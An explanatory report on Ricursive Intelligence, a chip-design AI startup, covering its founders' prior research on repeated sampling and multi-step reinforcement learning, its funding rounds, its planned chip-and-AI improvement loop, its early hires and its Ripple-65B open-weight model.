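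An early paper from the lab asked what happens if a model gets many attempts at a problem instead of one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, call this repeated sampling. They measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. Suppose a model makes N attempts at a problem and c of them are correct. The chance that a random selection of k attempts contains a correct one is

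1 − (ways to choose k of the N − c wrong attempts) / (ways to choose k of all N attempts)

With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, this is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent. A single attempt would succeed 20 percent of the time. Coverage at k attempts is the average over all the problems.

The best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues from GitHub with tests that check each fix. In July 2024, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43 percent. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6 percent, while one attempt per issue with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7 percent.

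Coverage often rises in a regular way. Brown and colleagues found that it roughly follows

coverage ≈ exp(a · kᵇ)

where a and b depend on the model and the task. For the DeepSeek model, the results at 1 and 250 attempts give a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. The formula then predicts about 27 percent at five attempts, fairly close to the 29.6 percent they measured. The fit is worse for some other tasks.

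Making many attempts only helps if something can pick out the correct one. Software tests and programs that check formal proofs can do that, but ordinary maths problems have no such checker. On one set of these, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised its coverage from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000. But when the team chose the final answer by majority vote or with a reward model (a network that scores answers), the best improvement was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent, because these methods often missed correct answers the model had produced. Chip layout is easier in this respect, because software can score any layout, although slowly.

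### Rewarding each step

In April 2025, Goldie and Mirhoseini published their main joint paper on language models, *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*. They and their colleagues trained a model to answer questions that take several steps and a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator. Two co-authors were at Google DeepMind, and the fifth author was Manning. Because the founders are joint first authors, the paper is much better evidence of their own ideas than the Anthropic papers.

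The team started with 10,000 questions from HotPotQA, which each require information from several Wikipedia paragraphs, and 7,500 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters, tried each one five times. At every step it could reason in writing and then either use the tool or give a final answer. This produced 87,500 records of attempts, which the team calls trajectories.

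They compared four ways of filtering this data: keep everything, keep only trajectories with a correct final answer, keep only those in which every step was reasonable, or require both. A stronger model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged whether each step was reasonable given what came before.

For training, they cut each trajectory into one example per step, so a trajectory with four steps gives four examples. Gemma sees everything up to that point and proposes the next step, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scores the proposal. The aim is to maximise

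J(θ) = E[R(a | s)]

where s is the situation so far, a is the proposed step, R is Gemini's score and θ stands for Gemma's parameters. AlphaChip, by contrast, got its only reward after the last macro. Because the team had generated the trajectories beforehand, training never had to wait for a search engine. It also required no correct answers, only Gemini's opinion of each step.

These are the shares of questions the model answered correctly before and after training:

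| Test | Before | After training on maths | After training on HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| HotPotQA | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| CofCA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| BeerQA | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| MuSiQue | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The abstract reports relative gains of 11 to 21.5 percent, which are 5 to 14 percentage points in absolute terms. The most interesting result is that training only on HotPotQA with a search engine also improved maths with a calculator by 11 points, so the model seems to have learned something general about working in steps. Smaller versions of Gemma didn't show the same transfer.

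Another unexpected result was that the model learned best from trajectories filtered for reasonable steps, whether or not the final answer was correct. Keeping only trajectories with correct answers usually produced a worse model than not filtering. Goldie and colleagues suspect that the method benefits from having both good and bad examples. When they instead trained Gemma to imitate the trajectories, it did worse than before training.

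A weakness of the tests is that Gemma 2 judged its own answers, except on the maths problems. But the team also ran three of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, and the gains were still 8 to 9 points. The gains may come partly from Gemma absorbing the knowledge of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the stronger model that scored it. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the trained Gemma beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on CofCA and BeerQA.

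### What they took to chip design

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Mirhoseini says language models will be useful for some stages of chip design but not enough for all of it. Much of the work, such as placement, is optimisation over huge graphs and needs specialised AI. She wants these specialised programs to be very fast so that language models can iterate around them. This fits the lesson from repeated sampling that many attempts are useful only with a good way to check them.

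Synthetic data is the main idea the founders took from this period. Goldie says existing open-source chip data is "not that interesting or meaningful". Customers are willing to share their designs, but the founders don't want to train on them because they want to keep each customer's data private and separate. Goldie expects synthetic data to provide "orders and orders of magnitude more" data than any customer could.

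Their published work supports only part of this plan. In the 2025 paper, the attempts were synthetic but the questions came from existing datasets. The equivalent for chips would be generating many layouts for real netlists, which AlphaChip already did when it trained on real TPU blocks. If Ricursive doesn't train on customers' designs, it will probably need to generate realistic netlists too, which seems much harder. A language model can write a plausible question from a few examples, as it did for Kundu and colleagues, but a synthetic circuit has to resemble real chips closely enough for what a system learns from it to apply to them.

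## The company: founding, launch, first team and first year

AlphaChip had automated one step of physical design, and Goldie and Mirhoseini now wanted to automate the whole process. The industry analyst Peddie writes in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* that they left Google and founded the company in 2025.

Mirhoseini told Sequoia Capital that the idea of starting a company grew out of several moments in the AlphaChip project. The program beat human engineers on some blocks. Later, a chip with its layouts came back from the factory and worked, which mattered because a mistake could have been very costly. She also saw the model improve as it solved more blocks, and concluded that an AI could learn from far more chips than any engineer ever sees.

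But Google had been taping out AlphaChip layouts since 2020, so none of this explains the wait. She says the company also needed language models, AI methods for optimising graphs, synthetic data and very large-scale computing, and that these were now ready. This is plausible, because the language models of 2020 could do very little of the coding and checking that comes before layout. Investors were also willing to give new AI companies more money by 2025, which she doesn't mention.

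### Two funding rounds in eight weeks

At its launch on 2 December 2025, Ricursive Intelligence announced $35 million in seed funding, led by Sequoia, at a $750 million valuation. Peddie lists Modern Capital, 49 Palms and Striker as the other seed investors. In its next round, on 26 January 2026, the company raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, with Nvidia's venture arm, DST Global, Felicis Ventures and Radical AI among the new investors (Ricursive Intelligence, 2026). It planned to spend the money on staff and computing power.

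The $4 billion valuation includes the new money, so the investors bought 7.5 percent of the company and valued the rest at $3.7 billion, nearly five times the December figure. According to Peddie, the company had fewer than 10 employees at the time.

In this market, the $335 million Ricursive received is weak evidence that the company has something, though Peddie argues that it wouldn't have received the money otherwise. Rounds of $100 million or more took in over 40 percent of all seed and Series A money in the first weeks of 2026, according to a calculation by the data company Crunchbase cited in Fortune (2026). Humans&, another new AI lab, had just raised a $480 million seed round. In *Investing in Ricursive Intelligence*, Lightspeed partners Chahal, Mhatre and Cader (2026) mention "rapid technical progress" since the founding but don't describe any of it.

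It is unclear whether Google has a stake in the company or licenses any technology to it. Google is not among the investors listed in either funding announcement, though the January list ends with "and others". People sometimes call Ricursive a Google spin-out, but this is only known to be true in the loose sense that its founders came from Google.

### The loop between chips and AI

The founders describe a form of recursive self-improvement that runs through hardware:

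1. AI designs a chip for a particular kind of AI model, in weeks instead of two to three years.
2. The chip runs that model faster, or on less power, than a general-purpose chip would.
3. Developers get more useful computation for the same money, and models tend to improve predictably with more computation (the "scaling laws").
4. The better models design the next chip.

The first step matters most to them because chips and models currently develop at different speeds. GPUs are good at the large matrix multiplications in neural networks, but they weren't originally designed for that. A chip built for one type of model should do better, but if designing it takes two or three years, researchers may have moved on to another type by the time it arrives. With faster design, engineers could develop the model and the chip together. TBPN Digest's *Ricursive Intelligence raises $35M from Sequoia to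 use AI for chip design* (2025), a summary of a talk-show interview with Goldie, gives the target as a tenfold improvement in total cost of ownership, the cost of buying and running the hardware.

Design is only part of each turn of the loop, though. Suppose design takes 24 months, manufacturing and installing the chips takes 8, and training the next model takes 4, for a total of 36 months. If AI cuts design to one month, a turn takes 13 months, which is nearly three times as fast. Even instant design would leave 12 months per turn.

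AlphaChip helped lay out the TPUs on which Google trains its models, which is good evidence that AI can contribute to chips for AI. To close the loop, the new chips would also have to make AlphaChip better, and Goldie doesn't claim that they did. She attributes its improvement from one TPU generation to the next to training on more blocks. Some of the company's admirers therefore go too far in suggesting that the loop has already run once. Chahal and colleagues write that the idea has been "demonstrated at production scale", and DEJAN's *Ricursive*, a blog post, credits the founders with a working version at Google.

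The loop also explains the company's name. Goldie says the odd spelling makes its first two letters match the initials of Ricursive Intelligence.

Despite its spelling, Ricursive is easily confused with Recursive Superintelligence, a separate company led by the AI researcher Richard Socher. Recursive came out of stealth on 13 May 2026 with over $650 million in funding at a $4.65 billion valuation, according to its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026). GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* describes a system that learns to improve its own code. GV, which co-led the round, is the venture capital firm of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so it would be easy to mistake this investment for one in Ricursive.

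### From "fabless" to "designless"

Chip companies once assumed that they had to own a factory, or fab. Then TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, began building chips for anyone who sent it a design, and "fabless" companies such as Nvidia became very valuable. Goldie and Mirhoseini want to make it possible for a company to do without a design team too. According to Sequoia Capital's *Ricursive Intelligence*, the client would choose the trade-offs, such as speed against power, and Ricursive would deliver a design ready for the factory. AlphaChip already did something like this on a small scale. Goldie says it could produce many layouts with different trade-offs, each of which would have taken humans weeks, so an engineer only had to choose one.

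The economic argument is fairly strong. Sequoia Capital estimates that software accounts for 5 to 15 percent of the cost of designing a chip, and labour for 50 to 70 percent. For a chip that costs $600 million to design, that is $30–90 million for software and $300–420 million for labour. A company that sells finished designs can therefore aim at a much larger share of the budget than one that sells tools. Speed is worth money too. Sequoia cites reports that a delay of several months to Nvidia's Blackwell chips could cost more than $10 billion in revenue.

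In the first phase of its plan, Ricursive would speed up the work of existing chip designers. Mirhoseini names Nvidia, AMD, Arm and MediaTek as the kind of customers she has in mind. The next phase would serve companies that run some AI workload at large scale but have no chip team. Goldie also mentions devices that need very low power or fast responses, such as hearing aids and augmented-reality glasses. Hawley (2026) quotes her on a further step in *Ricursive Intelligence Secures $4B Valuation for AI-Driven Chip Design*: "Why not build our own chips? Why not train our own models?"

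These phases are hard to reconcile because chip companies would have to share their designs with a supplier that plans to help others do without them, and that may also make its own chips. The conflict is clearest with Nvidia, which is an investor, a hoped-for customer and the leading seller of the general-purpose chips that Ricursive wants to improve on. The founders' promise not to train on customers' designs would only partly resolve this.

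Ricursive also faces competition from the established EDA companies. Converge Digest, a trade publication, points out that Cadence and Synopsys already have the customers, the libraries of ready-made components and the tools that factories have approved for final checks. Both have also been adding AI to their products. Goldie replies that Ricursive is an AI lab that wants to rethink the process and optimise several stages together, while the established companies improve one module at a time. This is a real difference, but a customer will still want approved tools before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a chip. Ricursive will probably have to work with its competitors' software for years, as AlphaChip did.

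The effect on engineers is also fairly unclear. Goldie compares them to programmers who use AI coding tools, do less of the work by hand and get more done. She adds that the answer may change as the company moves through its phases, and its plan to spare customers the need for "hundreds or thousands" of in-house experts suggests that it will.

### The first team

Within a few weeks of incorporating the company, the founders had hired Jiwoo Pak, Yi-Chen Lu, Dan Zhang and Ebrahim Songhori. Pak and Songhori had co-authored the *Nature* paper on AlphaChip. Zhang had led a Google project with Songhori and both founders to search automatically for chip architectures suited to particular neural networks. That work was close to the co-design the company now wants to do.

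Lu came from outside this group. He was first author of RL-CCD, a paper that uses reinforcement learning to adjust the timing of a chip's clock and data signals. It won the best-paper award at the Design Automation Conference in 2023, and Mirhoseini cites it as an example of AlphaChip's influence on other researchers.

The company has since hired more widely. Its profile on the DAC conference website, *Ricursive*, claims two further best-paper awards for team members, from 2025 and 2026, and lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Nvidia, Cadence and Apple among their former employers. In the Sequoia interview, Goldie said she was looking for specialists in every stage of chip design and of language model training. Ten months later, the language model specialists had produced the company's first public release.

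### Ripple-65B Preview

Ricursive released Ripple-65B Preview, an open-weight language model, on 4 November 2026. It has 65 billion parameters, and the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including commercially. The announcement, Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*, describes it as a general-purpose version of the model behind the company's chip-design platform. The main result is on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests how well a model completes computing tasks by typing commands into a terminal:

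| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple-65B Preview | Ricursive | 65 | 80.52 |
| Beam | Reflection | 501 | 80.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816 | 76.4 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 975 | 63.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 550 | 56.4 |

The company calls this the best score of any American open-weight model, which leaves out Chinese models. The lead over Beam is too small to mean much. Ripple's matching a model almost eight times its size is more impressive, though the table somewhat exaggerates the difference in size. Ripple is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token (a word or part of a word), while other labs mostly build mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of theirs.

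The team chose a dense model because it is simpler to train, a surprising choice for a company whose CTO helped make mixture-of-experts work at scale. They kept their Nvidia chips running at 40 percent of theoretical peak speed without writing any special low-level code. They also made the model narrow and deep, with 80 layers, and gave it extra attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text. To save computation elsewhere, they limited more of the layers to a short stretch of recent text.

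The company also claims that Ripple runs efficiently on small machines with slow memory, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark, but this is only partly convincing. A 65-billion-parameter model fits on such a machine, unlike one with 500 billion. However, a dense model normally has to read every parameter from memory for each token it generates, so slow memory should reduce its speed more than that of a mixture-of-experts model of the same size.

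The team settled the details using what they call a model ladder, trying each change on small models and keeping it only if it still helped on larger ones. One change to how information flows between layers helped small models but brought no improvement at 4 billion parameters, so they dropped it. Another made no difference in the smallest models but began to help at 4 billion. At that size, the final recipe matched the code prediction of their starting point, the recipe for the open model Olmo 3, with as little as one-sixteenth of the computation. It also included much more code in the training data, so part of this gain probably reflects a narrower focus rather than a better design.

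After training on 12 trillion tokens of text, Ripple went through reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks the team had generated. They bought no data for this stage and added harder tasks as the model improved. They report that this stage took 1.4 million attempts, about 70 times fewer than Beam. This is the best evidence so far that the founders are right to rely on synthetic data, at least for coding, though it doesn't show that they can generate realistic circuits.

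Ricursive says developing Ripple cost $32 million in total, including failed experiments, or about a tenth of the money it had raised. It estimates that Reflection's Beam cost ten times as much. It bases this on a report that Reflection had committed to spending $150 million a month on computing and on Reflection's statement that training took eight weeks, which together imply about $300 million. But Reflection may have used some of that computing capacity for other work, and the estimate leaves out Reflection's earlier research spending, so the true ratio could be quite different.

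On other tests, Ripple trails Inkling 2 Small, another recent Western open-weight model, according to Le Fil IA's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Decoder. Ricursive's announcement does not mention that model. Weaker results on these tests are to be expected from a model trained so heavily on code, and they may not matter much to the company. Chip designers control most of their software with scripts, so it makes sense for Ricursive to build a model that is good at terminal work. However, the announcement does not include a test of chip design.

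### The first year against the plan

In January 2026, Sequoia's interviewers asked the founders what they hoped to accomplish within a year. The founders said they wanted strong commercial partnerships and a first product available to chip designers in general, beyond their early partners. Mirhoseini said the product would tackle the slowest parts of chip design and cover more of the process than existing tools.

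As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have announced a customer, a finished chip or a chip-design product. Ripple isn't the product the company described, although a version of it runs inside the company's platform. Chip companies are secretive, so it may have unannounced partnerships. A new chip also normally takes longer than a year, though that is a somewhat weaker excuse for a company that promises to cut design time to weeks.

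General-purpose AI labs have also started to design chips with their own models. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip, as well as the designs of some processor cores. It is also working with AMD, which Mirhoseini had hoped to have as a customer. Circuits and processor cores start out as code, so OpenAI's results don't refute her view that placement and similar problems need specialised AI. But they suggest that Ricursive will face strong competition in the stages of chip design where language models are useful, and that much of its advantage will have to come from its specialised methods.

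### Superintelligence as the goal

The launch announcement presents faster chip design as a way to reach artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In it, Goldie says that closing the loop "can accelerate progress toward artificial superintelligence", and Mirhoseini describes the hardware that superintelligence will need. Neither discusses risk there, although both had contributed to research at Anthropic on making models less harmful and less likely to seek power. If the loop works as they hope, people will have less time to test each generation of AI before the next one arrives.

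The founders were just as optimistic when Sequoia's interviewers asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Goldie imagined companies with many employees that are really "a bunch of compute", and said that eventually everyone might be able to take a vacation. Mirhoseini expected extreme productivity for every human being and "lots of good things". Her one condition was that people take care to share the wealth.

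Few named critics have challenged the company on any of this. Peddie mentions unnamed critics who say self-improving AI still works only for narrow tasks. Goldie told Sequoia that the plan was very ambitious and that many people were surely sceptical.
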